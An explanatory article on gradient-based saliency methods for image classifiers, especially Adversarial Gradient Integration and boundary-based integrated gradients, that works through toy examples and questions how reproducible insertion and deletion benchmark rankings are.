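# Saliency maps built from adversarial examples, and the reproducibility of interpretability benchmarks

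## Saliency maps, adversarial examples and the scores used to compare methods

A saliency map (or attribution map) gives every feature of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Shown as a heatmap, it can reveal that an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, or help a doctor see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. A saliency method takes a model and an input and returns such a map. Many methods exist, and they often give different maps for the same model and picture.

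One family of saliency methods grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that a model changes its decision. These methods follow the alteration step by step and add up gradients along the way. Researchers rank these and other saliency methods mainly by insertion and deletion scores, and a paper introducing a new method usually includes a table in which the method beats older ones. Such a table is of little use unless another researcher, using a different random seed or other reasonable settings, would get roughly the same ranking.

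### Class scores and the plain gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a class score for each possible class. A softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The model's decision is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, is a common test dataset.

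The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels gives one slope per pixel, which is how fast the score would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated these slopes as a saliency map. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. Close to any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the slopes. For a colour picture, they kept the largest absolute slope among each pixel's three colour channels. They used the raw class score rather than the class's probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

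This is the plain gradient, the oldest saliency method, which papers list as "Saliency", "SM" or "SaliencyMap". *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents it first and warns that its maps tend to be noisy.

A more serious problem than noise is that the plain gradient can give no credit to an input that accounts for the entire output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit. Large networks flatten out in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, tracks the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a picture fades in from a blank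 image. The output for the correct class rises sharply at first and then barely changes, so the gradient at the finished picture is measured where the output is almost flat. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the picture, but that is seldom what a user wants to know.

### Integrated gradients and the reference input

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, integrated gradients, collects slopes along a whole route instead of reading them only at its end. The route starts at a reference input x′, which should convey an absence of signal (for images they chose black), and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. With F for the model's output, the credit of feature i is

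$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The credit for pixel i is the average slope for that pixel over all the images on the line, multiplied by the change in that pixel's value from x′ to x. The credits for all the pixels add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. With 20 to 300 steps, the credits usually add up to within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), which the user can check by comparing the two.

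A model with two features, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. Let its output for class 1 be F = sigmoid(2a + b − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 1), the output is sigmoid(1) = 0.731. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for a is always twice the slope for b, and both features change by the same amount, so a gets two thirds of the credit. On the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a does not change, so its factor (x − x′) is zero and b gets all the credit.

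| Reference input | Output at the reference | Difference to explain | Credit of a | Credit of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | 0.612 | 0.408 | 0.204 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.231 |

Both rows are correct. The first explains why the output is 0.731 rather than 0.119, and the second explains why it is 0.731 rather than 0.500. A saliency map of this type always explains why the model gave one output rather than another, and the reference input determines that other output.

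The credits also depend on the path. Starting from (0, 0), raising a first and then b gives a credit of 0.381 to a and 0.231 to b; raising b first gives 0.462 to a and 0.150 to b. Both splits are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with a theorem that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight-line method always gives equal credit to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. A method that uses a curved path loses that guarantee, so the choice of path needs another justification.

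*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* is the standard discussion of how much the choice of reference input matters on real images. Its first point is that a pixel with the same colour as the reference gets zero credit, however the model uses it, because of the factor (x − x′). With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale drop out of the map. The article compares this with a medical model in which a blood sugar value of zero stands for "no information". A patient whose blood sugar really was zero would be dying, but the map would give that value no weight.

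The article then tries replacements. The valid image farthest from the input avoids the blind spot but carries much information about the input, so it no longer represents absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise can match the input by chance at some pixels. Averaging over many noise images fixes this but requires more computation. Real training images can serve as references in the same way.

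To compare these options, the study ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the top-ranked ones and measured how much the class score fell. References drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a method can score well because it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. The study did not identify a single best reference.

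Sundararajan and colleagues also warn about using an adversarial image as the reference. Someone could minutely alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". The altered image would pass the test of a near-zero output, but the map could then show artefacts of that image. Pan, Li and Zhu's *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* nevertheless introduces a method that starts its integration from adversarial examples, though these lie close to the input.

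### Adversarial examples and signed-gradient attacks

The inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another form its decision boundary. In the two-feature model, the boundary is the line 2a + b = 2, where the output is 0.5. An adversarial example lies just across the boundary from an ordinary input, often so close that a person sees no difference. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the model must output a particular wrong class. Other models also misclassify many adversarial examples, and transferable attacks are designed to produce examples like these.

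Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a single step is often enough. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's confidence in the correct class y shrinks. The attack computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

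$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

No pixel changes by more than ε, but thousands of small changes add up when they all move the output in the same direction. For a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For models of this kind, which apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum, no other change within the same limit moves the output further toward the wrong class. The two-feature model is also of this kind. A step of 0.4 from (1, 1) leads to (0.6, 0.6), where the output is 0.450 and the decision has flipped.

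Deep networks bend, so the best direction changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, the two-feature model's output is 0.668, 0.599 and 0.525 after the first three steps, and the fourth step takes it across the decision boundary to 0.450. For a targeted attack, the rule instead subtracts the signed gradient of J(x, target), which raises the probability of the chosen class. Neither version is guaranteed to succeed, and some searches end with the model still classifying the input correctly.

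Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the iterated rule under its general name, projected gradient descent, and started it from random points near the image. It became the usual test for defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also found that from 100,000 random starts around the same image, the search ended at almost the same loss every time, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. An attacker can use any of them, but if a saliency method adds up gradients on the way to one, its map may depend on which one the search happened to reach.

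### The insertion and deletion scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two scores along with a saliency method. The method covers random parts of an image with masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence. Deletion assumes that removing what caused a decision should undo the decision. The procedure for one image and one map is as follows.

1. Record the model's confidence in the class on the intact image.
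2. Set the most important pixels, according to the map, to a fill value (zero in the original version) and record the confidence again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixel remains.
4. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area means that the model's confidence dropped sharply early on, which researchers take as the sign of a good map. For the insertion score, they start with an image with its detail removed, restore pixels in order of importance, and treat a high area as better. They average both scores over many images, often a thousand or more.

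In a simple example, an image has four pixels, each with value 1, and a model's confidence is 0.1 + 0.5p₁ + 0.2p₂ + 0.1p₃, so the fourth pixel has no effect. Both scores use a fill value of zero. One map ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, which is the order of their effect on the model's confidence, and the other ranks them in reverse.

| Map and score | Confidence after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|
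| Correct order, deletion | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Correct order, insertion | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Reversed order, deletion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Reversed order, insertion | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.30 |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining the five points. It equals half the first value plus the middle three values plus half the last, all divided by four. A map affects the area only through its ranking of the pixels, so a map that gave pixel 1 a million times the credit of pixel 2 would score the same as one that gave them almost equal credit, if both ranked the pixels in the same order.

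In this model the pixels contribute independently, so the two scores add up to 1 for any ranking and always agree. Real networks have redundant evidence, which can make the scores disagree. Suppose instead that confidence is 0.9 if pixel 1 or pixel 2 is present and 0.1 if neither is. The rankings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 2 both get an insertion score of 0.80, because one of the two pixels is enough to restore full confidence. Their deletion scores are 0.40 and 0.80, because only the first ranking removes both pixels early. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related disagreement in practice, with sharper maps doing better on deletion and more spread-out maps doing better on insertion. A method can therefore do better than others on one score and worse on the other, even when both are calculated correctly.

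Researchers also have to choose the fill value, which affects the score. In the first toy model, filling with mid-grey (0.5) instead of black doubles the deletion score of the correct map from 0.30 to 0.60. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred copy of the image because inserting pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch of the image can lead the classifier to detect a balloon. Starting from the blurred copy also raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they used a constant colour, since a good classifier can infer small blurred regions from their surroundings. Pan and colleagues start insertion from a blank image, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes a variant that blurs the starting image segment by segment, with separate noise in each. Insertion scores reported in two papers for the same method and model can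 therefore measure different quantities, and changing the fill can change how the methods rank.

### Three baselines and two kinds of repetition

Papers on saliency use the word "baseline" for three unrelated things. In integrated gradients, it is the reference input, which is part of the saliency method, so changing it changes the map. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, it is the black image from which insertion starts. This image supplies the fill value used in scoring, so changing it changes the map's score but not the map itself. In most results tables, a baseline is an existing method that the new one has to outperform. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses an edge detector that does not depend on the model as a baseline.

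"Baseline" can mean a reference input, a fill value or a comparison method, and all three can appear in one experiment. Pan and colleagues use the word for the reference input of integrated gradients and for the methods they compare against, including integrated gradients. Their insertion score also starts from a blank image, which supplies the fill value. A reader who learns only that a study "used a black baseline" cannot tell whether black was used to compute the map, the score or both. Using the three specific terms avoids this ambiguity.

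"Reproducible" can also mean two things. Rerunning the same code on the same data, with the same settings and random seed, checks whether the published program produces the published numbers. In an independent repetition, other people test the same claim with their own code, images or models to see whether it holds beyond the original set-up. A result can pass the first check and fail the second. Tomsett and colleagues set aside the usual test-retest check, which repeats the same measurement and compares the results, because a method without random steps, applied to a fixed model, returns the same map each time.

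A rerun with fresh random numbers falls between the two. Petsiuk and colleagues ran their method three times on ImageNet with ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and reported an insertion score of 0.7267 with a standard deviation of 0.0006. Grad-CAM, an older method that works from a late layer of the network, scored 0.6766. The gap is about 80 times the standard deviation, so the random choice of covers does not explain it. But the three runs shared everything else, including the blurred start, so their small spread does not measure how a different start would affect the gap.

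### Why most maps have no answer key

A classifier's accuracy can be tested against labels, such as "koala" for a picture of a koala, but no one has a comparable label for how much each pixel contributed to a network's decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that completeness supplies only one equation, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 unknown credits, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. Further axioms rule out some of these maps but still leave more than one. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs and averages over every order in which the features could change, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients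 but concede that this preference is "somewhat subjective".

Human judgement is not a reliable standard for scoring saliency maps. People can draw a box around the car in a photograph, but a network may have recognised the car partly by the road. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that scoring against the box would then penalise a map for correctly highlighting the road. Insertion and deletion avoid human judgement by measuring how the model's confidence changes as pixels are added or removed. However, the partly erased images are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training, so confidence may fall because important pixels are gone or because the image looks unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate the faults of a map from those of the model or the altered images, so they turned to axioms.

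Experimenters can check a saliency map against a known answer if they build that answer into the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct class. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Maps from a method related to integrated gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector traced the outline of the digit, which most people would have called the better explanation. It is uncertain how far such cases apply to ordinary models. Tomsett and colleagues also tried to generate images with known answers, but they could do so only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they saw on more complex ones.

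## Integrating gradients along an attack path

Integrated gradients leaves the choice of reference input to the user, and Pan and colleagues objected in 2021 that no rule determines that choice. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), starts from an adversarial example, which an attack computes from the model and the image. It adds up gradients along the path the attack took instead of along a straight line.

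### Explaining a class by its rivals

A classifier that labels a picture "koala" has also rejected every other label. AGI explains these rejections one wrong class at a time and adds up the results. The argument for doing so starts from the fact that the class probabilities sum to 1 for every picture. A sum that never changes has a gradient of zero. With f^i for the probability of class i and t for the true class, this gives

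$$\sum_i \nabla_x f^i(x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_x f^t(x) = -\sum_{i\neq t}\nabla_x f^i(x).$$

Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the probabilities of the two wrong classes in a three-class model at rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of the true class must then rise at a rate of exactly 0.4, because the three probabilities sum to 1. This doesn't hold for raw class scores, which Simonyan and colleagues preferred for the plain gradient, because they can all rise together.

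A map for a single wrong class shows what separates two particular classes. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the map for "koala" against "toilet tissue" highlights only the animal, while the map for "koala" against "polecat" also highlights the tree trunk. They suggest that the trunk counts against "polecat" because polecats do not live in trees. This explanation is a guess based on one picture, but one could test it by erasing the trunk and checking whether the probability of "polecat" rises.

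### The path integral

Let γ(α) be the picture at point α of a route that begins at the adversarial example, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the original picture, γ(1) = x. AGI gives feature j the credit

$$\mathrm{AGI}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f^t(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_j}\,\frac{d\gamma_j(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

To compute a pixel's attribution, the method divides the attack path into short steps, multiplies the pixel's gradient by the change in its value at each step, and adds up the products. When the path is a straight line, the formula reduces to integrated gradients.

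Attributions integrated along any path between x and x′ satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to f^t(x) − f^t(x′), the amount by which the attack lowered the true class's probability. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient theorem, by which the integral of a function's gradient along a path depends only on the endpoints. For a straight path, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) requires the model to be differentiable along the path, though the kinks that ReLU produces do not break completeness.

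Pan and colleagues justify following the attack's route by the structure of the network's last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of learned features. The gradient of a score with respect to those features is constant, so steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line. They argue that this line is the shortest route in the space that matters for the decision, and that the chain rule converts it into a matching curve in pixel space.

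The conversion fails in general. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and w the weights of the target class. The score's gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀw, and a small move of the pixels in that direction moves the features along JJᵀw, which points along w only in special cases. AGI also climbs a probability rather than a raw score, and softmax bends the route further when there are more than two classes. Pan and colleagues remark that steepest ascent works even without a linear last stage, which is true, but the route is then not guaranteed to be the shortest. Their experiment is better evidence. They kept the adversarial end point but integrated along a straight line, and found the high credits scattered over the picture rather than concentrated on the object. The attack route is a plausible choice with some visual support, but it does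 not follow from the mathematics.

The axioms do not determine which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that other single-path methods also satisfy all the axioms and are easy to construct. In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) explain why a path built by gradient descent can also treat such features equally. If two interchangeable pixels start with equal values, their gradients are equal, so they move by equal amounts, stay equal along the whole path and receive the same attribution. The same reasoning applies to AGI, provided that swapping the two pixels changes neither the probability of the true class nor the probability of the target class.

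### The two algorithms

The first algorithm produces a map for one wrong class i, given a step size ε and a step limit m.

1. Start at the picture x, with every credit at zero.
2. Stop if the model's decision is class i or if m steps have passed.
3. Compute the gradients of f^i and f^t at the current picture.
4. Set the step d = ε · sign(∇f^i), which moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the probability of class i.
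5. Add −(slope of f^t) × d to each pixel's credit.
6. Move the picture by d and return to step 2.

Step 5 needs the minus sign because the attack moves away from the image, while the integral runs back towards it. A pixel gets positive attribution when the change that raises the score for class i lowers the score for the true class.

The second algorithm draws k wrong classes at random, runs the first algorithm for each, and adds up the k maps. Wang and colleagues describe an average rather than a sum, but dividing every credit by k doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so the insertion and deletion scores stay the same. Pan and colleagues sample the classes because running 999 attacks per ImageNet picture would take too long. They expect a sample to be enough because the comparisons overlap. For example, the features that separate a Labrador from a cat also separate a shepherd dog from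 a cat.

They used ε = 0.05, m = 20 and k = 20. That allows up to 400 steps with two gradients each, or up to 800 gradient computations, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. One picture took about 15 seconds with the ImageNet classifier InceptionV3 on an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card, and they estimate that it would take under a second if the 20 searches ran in parallel.

The signed step comes from the attack of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. Following the plain gradient can leave the search stuck at a local maximum before it reaches the decision boundary, so Pan and colleagues used the gradient's signs to cross the boundary more easily. The resulting path is no longer the curve of steepest ascent in the usual sense, although AGI is defined using that curve. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *MFABA* that, with signs, a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 moves as far as one with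 a gradient of 0.71.

Using the sign of the gradient also changes every pixel whose gradient is non-zero, so black pixels can receive attribution, which is impossible for integrated gradients with a black reference. On a picture of an Indian elephant standing in shadow, AGI highlighted the dark body that integrated gradients left out.

The search continues if the model switches to a wrong class other than i, because it is looking only for class i. If it runs out of steps, the algorithm keeps the credits gathered so far, even though the end point may not be an adversarial example for class i or any other class. The published procedure also has no clipping, and twenty steps of 0.05 can move a pixel by 1, the entire range on a scale from 0 to 1. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest altered input that the model assigns to the target class, but their algorithm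 returns the first such input it reaches, which may be farther away.

### A worked example

In the two-feature model, F = sigmoid(2a + b − 2) is the probability of class 1, and 1 − F is the probability of class 0. Class 0 is the only wrong class, so there is no need to sample a target class. The slope of F is 2F(1 − F) with respect to a and F(1 − F) with respect to b. Lowering either feature makes class 0 more likely, so with a step size of 0.25, each signed step subtracts 0.25 from both.

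| Point (a, b) | F | Slope for a | Slope for b | Credit added to a | Credit added to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.731 | 0.393 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.062 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.378 | search stops | | | |

Two steps flip the class. The credits are 0.221 for a and 0.111 for b, a total of 0.332, but the output fell by 0.354 (from 0.731 to 0.378, with the difference taken before rounding). About 6% of the change is missing because the algorithm uses the slope at the start of each step for the whole step, and F gets steeper toward the decision boundary. An exact integral along the same path would give 0.236 for a and 0.118 for b.

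*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls this kind of error the completeness delta and measures it for each sample. For AGI, each single-class map should sum to the fall in the true class's probability, so a map summed over 20 classes should match the sum of the 20 falls.

A smaller step reduces the error, but it also changes what the map explains. The next table shows results for the same model with a step size of 0.05, and with steps of length 0.25 that follow the gradient itself instead of its signs.

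| Step rule | Steps | End point | Fall in F | Credit of a | Credit of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, 0.25 | 2 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.354 | 0.221 | 0.111 |
| Signed, 0.05 | 7 | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.244 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Along the gradient, 0.25 | 2 | (0.55, 0.78) | 0.261 | 0.194 | 0.049 |

With steps of 0.05, the search stops soon after it crosses the boundary, so there is a smaller fall to divide between the features, and the missing part shrinks to under 2%. Following the gradient gives feature a four times the credit of b instead of twice, because a has twice the slope and also moves twice as far. Both splits add up to the full fall, apart from the step error. All three runs rank a above b in this model, but the order has far more chances to change in a network that takes many thousands of pixels as input.

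### The assumed link to integrated gradients

Having shown that the gradients of all classes cancel, Pan and colleagues go on to a claim about entire maps:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{AGI}_i \sim -\mathrm{IG}.$$

They explicitly assume that the explanations of all the separate comparisons add up to the explanation of the classification. Their reason is that recognising something as a koala amounts to telling it apart from everything else.

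The cancelling gradients do not imply this, because they are all taken at the same image, whereas attacks towards different classes follow different paths away from it. Even in the first step, taking the sign of each gradient discards the magnitudes on which the cancellation depends. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers one wrong class at a rate of 0.3 and raises another at a rate of 0.1, so that the true class rises at 0.2. The attack towards the first wrong class darkens the pixel by ε, and the attack towards the second brightens it by ε. The pixel's attribution is −0.2ε on the first path and +0.2ε on the second, which sums to zero even though the true class depends on the pixel.

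The minus sign in the formula is also a problem. Under the paper's definitions, the credits in both kinds of map add up to the fall in the probability of the same class, and this fall is normally a positive number. In the two-feature model, the totals are 0.332 for AGI and 0.612 for integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0).

An AGI map is therefore a sum of path integrals, one for each attack. Although each integral has a clear meaning, their sum does not, so testing is needed to determine whether the map is a good explanation.

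### The 2021 results

Pan and colleagues scored the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with two classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet152. Integrated gradients used a black image as its reference, and the insertion test started from a blank image. The number after "AGI" is the number of wrong classes drawn.

| Method | InceptionV3 insertion (higher is better) | InceptionV3 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
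|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI-1 | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI-5 | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI-10 | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI-20 | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes (AGI-20) has the best insertion score on both networks, well ahead of integrated gradients. The plain gradient is much closer. It trails AGI-20 by 0.024 on InceptionV3, where it beats AGI with 1, 5 or 10 classes, and by 0.096 on ResNet152. The table gives one average per cell and no measure of spread, so we can't tell from it whether drawing a new set of wrong classes would change the result by as much as 0.024.

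Deletion gives the opposite order. Integrated gradients is best on both networks and AGI-20 is worst, and AGI's score worsens as the number of classes grows, from 0.043 to 0.048 on InceptionV3 and from 0.044 to 0.060 on ResNet152. Pan and colleagues reply that all these scores are small, and that very small deletion scores are not very informative because erasing a few pixels can itself act as an adversarial attack. That is a fair reason to discount deletion here, but it leaves insertion as the only numerical evidence for AGI. Pan and colleagues interpret the insertion score as a sign of "the ability to detect the target object", which is not the same as faithfulness if the network relies on the background.

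*Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023), by the same three researchers and two others, compares methods by insertion score minus deletion score. Applied to the 2021 figures for InceptionV3, this measure halves AGI-20's lead over the plain gradient, to 0.012.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the table that a small sample of classes is enough. On InceptionV3, each added class raised the insertion score by about 0.014 between 1 and 10 classes, and by about 0.003 between 10 and 20. But the last ten classes added 0.029 in total, more than the final lead over the plain gradient, so which method ranked first on this network depended on the number of classes.

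Pan and colleagues also clipped the paper's heatmaps by percentile. They raised all credits below the 80th percentile to that value, lowered all credits above the 99th percentile to that value, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The floor hides weak credits, which they attribute to the background, and the ceiling keeps a few extreme pixels from making the rest hard to see. This makes any map look cleaner than the underlying credits. They treated every method's maps this way, and Li and colleagues, who reuse the procedure, also describe it as an aid to visualisation. The clipped maps should not be used for scoring, because clipping a 224 by 224 map leaves about 40,000 pixels tied at the bottom and about 500 tied at the top, and a program that ranked them for insertion or deletion would have to break the ties arbitrarily.

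Pan and colleagues also ran two sanity checks, prompted by a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency methods amount to edge detectors. The first replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, which should change the map substantially. The second changed the picture's label, which should also change the map. AGI's map changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only non-negative gradients back through the network, failed the second check because its map barely changed. The paper illustrates these results with one picture. Passing both checks shows that a map depends on the model and the label, but the map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

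### What replaces the reference input

The abstract of the 2021 paper states that AGI "doesn't rely on the choice of references", and later work has largely repeated this. Wang and colleagues call the method baseline-free. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) describes adversarial examples as a way to remove the ambiguity in choosing a reference.

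AGI's users no longer have to pick a reference image, which is a real gain, but the method still uses a reference input. As *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) puts it, importance has meaning only relative to what is "missing", and in AGI the adversarial example fills that role. Li and colleagues, who include all three inventors of AGI, acknowledged in 2023 that it needs baselines and paths as integrated gradients does, although AGI generates them.

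What generates them is a set of choices that the user still has to make:

- **The step size** (0.05 in the paper) affects the error in the sum, how far past the boundary the search lands, and, because networks bend, the route itself.
- **The step limit** (20) decides whether searches for distant classes finish or end early with partial credits.
- **The number of wrong classes** (20) moved the insertion score on InceptionV3 from 0.408 to 0.561.
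- **The draw of wrong classes** depends on the random seed, so the same picture and model can give different maps.

The released code defaults to 15 for both the step limit and the number of classes, so running it unchanged does not reproduce the paper's settings. Li and colleagues write that AGI, as a "global" method, involves no tuning parameter, but in the same paper they report running it with a step size of 0.05 and 20 wrong classes. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that both the path and the reference are hyperparameters in path methods generally.

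None of these numbers is better justified than the choice of a black image. Smaller steps at least bring the sum closer to completeness, but there is no similar guide for choosing the classes. Explaining why an image was labelled a koala rather than any of 20 random labels, most of them household objects, vehicles or unrelated animals, is different from explaining why it was not given one of the labels that scored nearly as high. Pan and colleagues suggest that selecting classes by their meaning might allow a smaller sample, but they did not try it.

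Zhuo and Ge list three properties of a good reference: the model assigns it to another class, it resembles real data, and it relates to the picture under study. An adversarial example has the first and third, but they judge that it usually doesn't resemble real data, a weakness that a hand-picked reference can avoid. Sundararajan and colleagues' warning about adversarial references also applies.

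Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABE*, also object that AGI follows the decision boundary of a single model, and that it uses only targeted attacks, which limits the paths it can explore. Dependence on one model is hardly a fault in a map meant to explain that model. The objection to targeted attacks is stronger, because a search aimed at a randomly drawn class can miss a much closer boundary with a class that was not drawn.

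## Later methods: nearest boundaries, untargeted attacks and transferable attacks

Most of the attack-based methods that came after AGI change either its random choice of target classes or its reliance on a single model's decision boundary. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) continues this line with FAMPE, a modified version of a 2024 method called AttEXplore. Other researchers keep the path but construct it differently. Zhuo and Ge's path runs from the image to an example of another class, and their method uses the gradients of the model's output at both ends. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, don't use an attack. They split the difference between the reference input and the image into components and add the largest first, so that broad structure appears before detail. Henry, Ruget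 and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, were motivated by the same problem as Pan and colleagues, that users have to supply the reference input.

Zhiyu Zhu, Zhibo Jin, Jiayu Zhang and Huaming Chen worked on five of the older attack-based methods: MFABA, AttEXplore, Iterative Search Attribution, Local Attribution and AttEXplore++.

### The nearest boundary and a straight path

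Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, kept the formula of integrated gradients and changed only the reference input. Their boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) starts from the nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathrm{BIG}(x) = \mathrm{IG}(x;\,x'), \qquad x' = \text{the closest input that the model puts in another class.}$$

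They start with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a plane. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the relative weight of each feature in the decision, and the gradient points in that direction at every input. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear. The gradient at an image gives the slope of the piece that contains the image, but the nearest boundary may lie in a piece with a different slope. The gradient can then be perpendicular to a plane that is not part of the network's actual decision boundary.

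One remedy is to take the gradient at the nearest adversarial example instead of at the image. Wang and colleagues found that on an ordinary ResNet50 this located objects no better than existing methods, probably because it captures only one of the boundary's many segments. BIG draws a line from the boundary to the image and adds up the gradients of all the linear regions the line crosses, weighting each by how much of the line lies in it. Starting from a black reference input makes the line much longer, which mixes in boundaries that may have little to do with the image.

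Finding the exact nearest boundary of such a network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues therefore run three different attacks and keep the closest adversarial example found within a time budget. They argue that AGI's single attack often ends farther from the input than necessary, and that its curved path can treat interchangeable features unequally.

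Which boundary point is nearest also depends on how one measures distance. In the two-feature model, F = sigmoid(2a + b − 2), the boundary point closest to (1, 1) in straight-line distance is (0.6, 0.8). The output falls by 0.231 between the two points, and BIG assigns 0.185 of this to a and 0.046 to b, a ratio of four to one. If distance means the largest change to any one feature, as in the signed attacks, the nearest boundary point is (0.667, 0.667) and the credits are 0.154 and 0.077, a ratio of two to one. Wang and colleagues use straight-line distance, which is a reasonable convention but affects the map.

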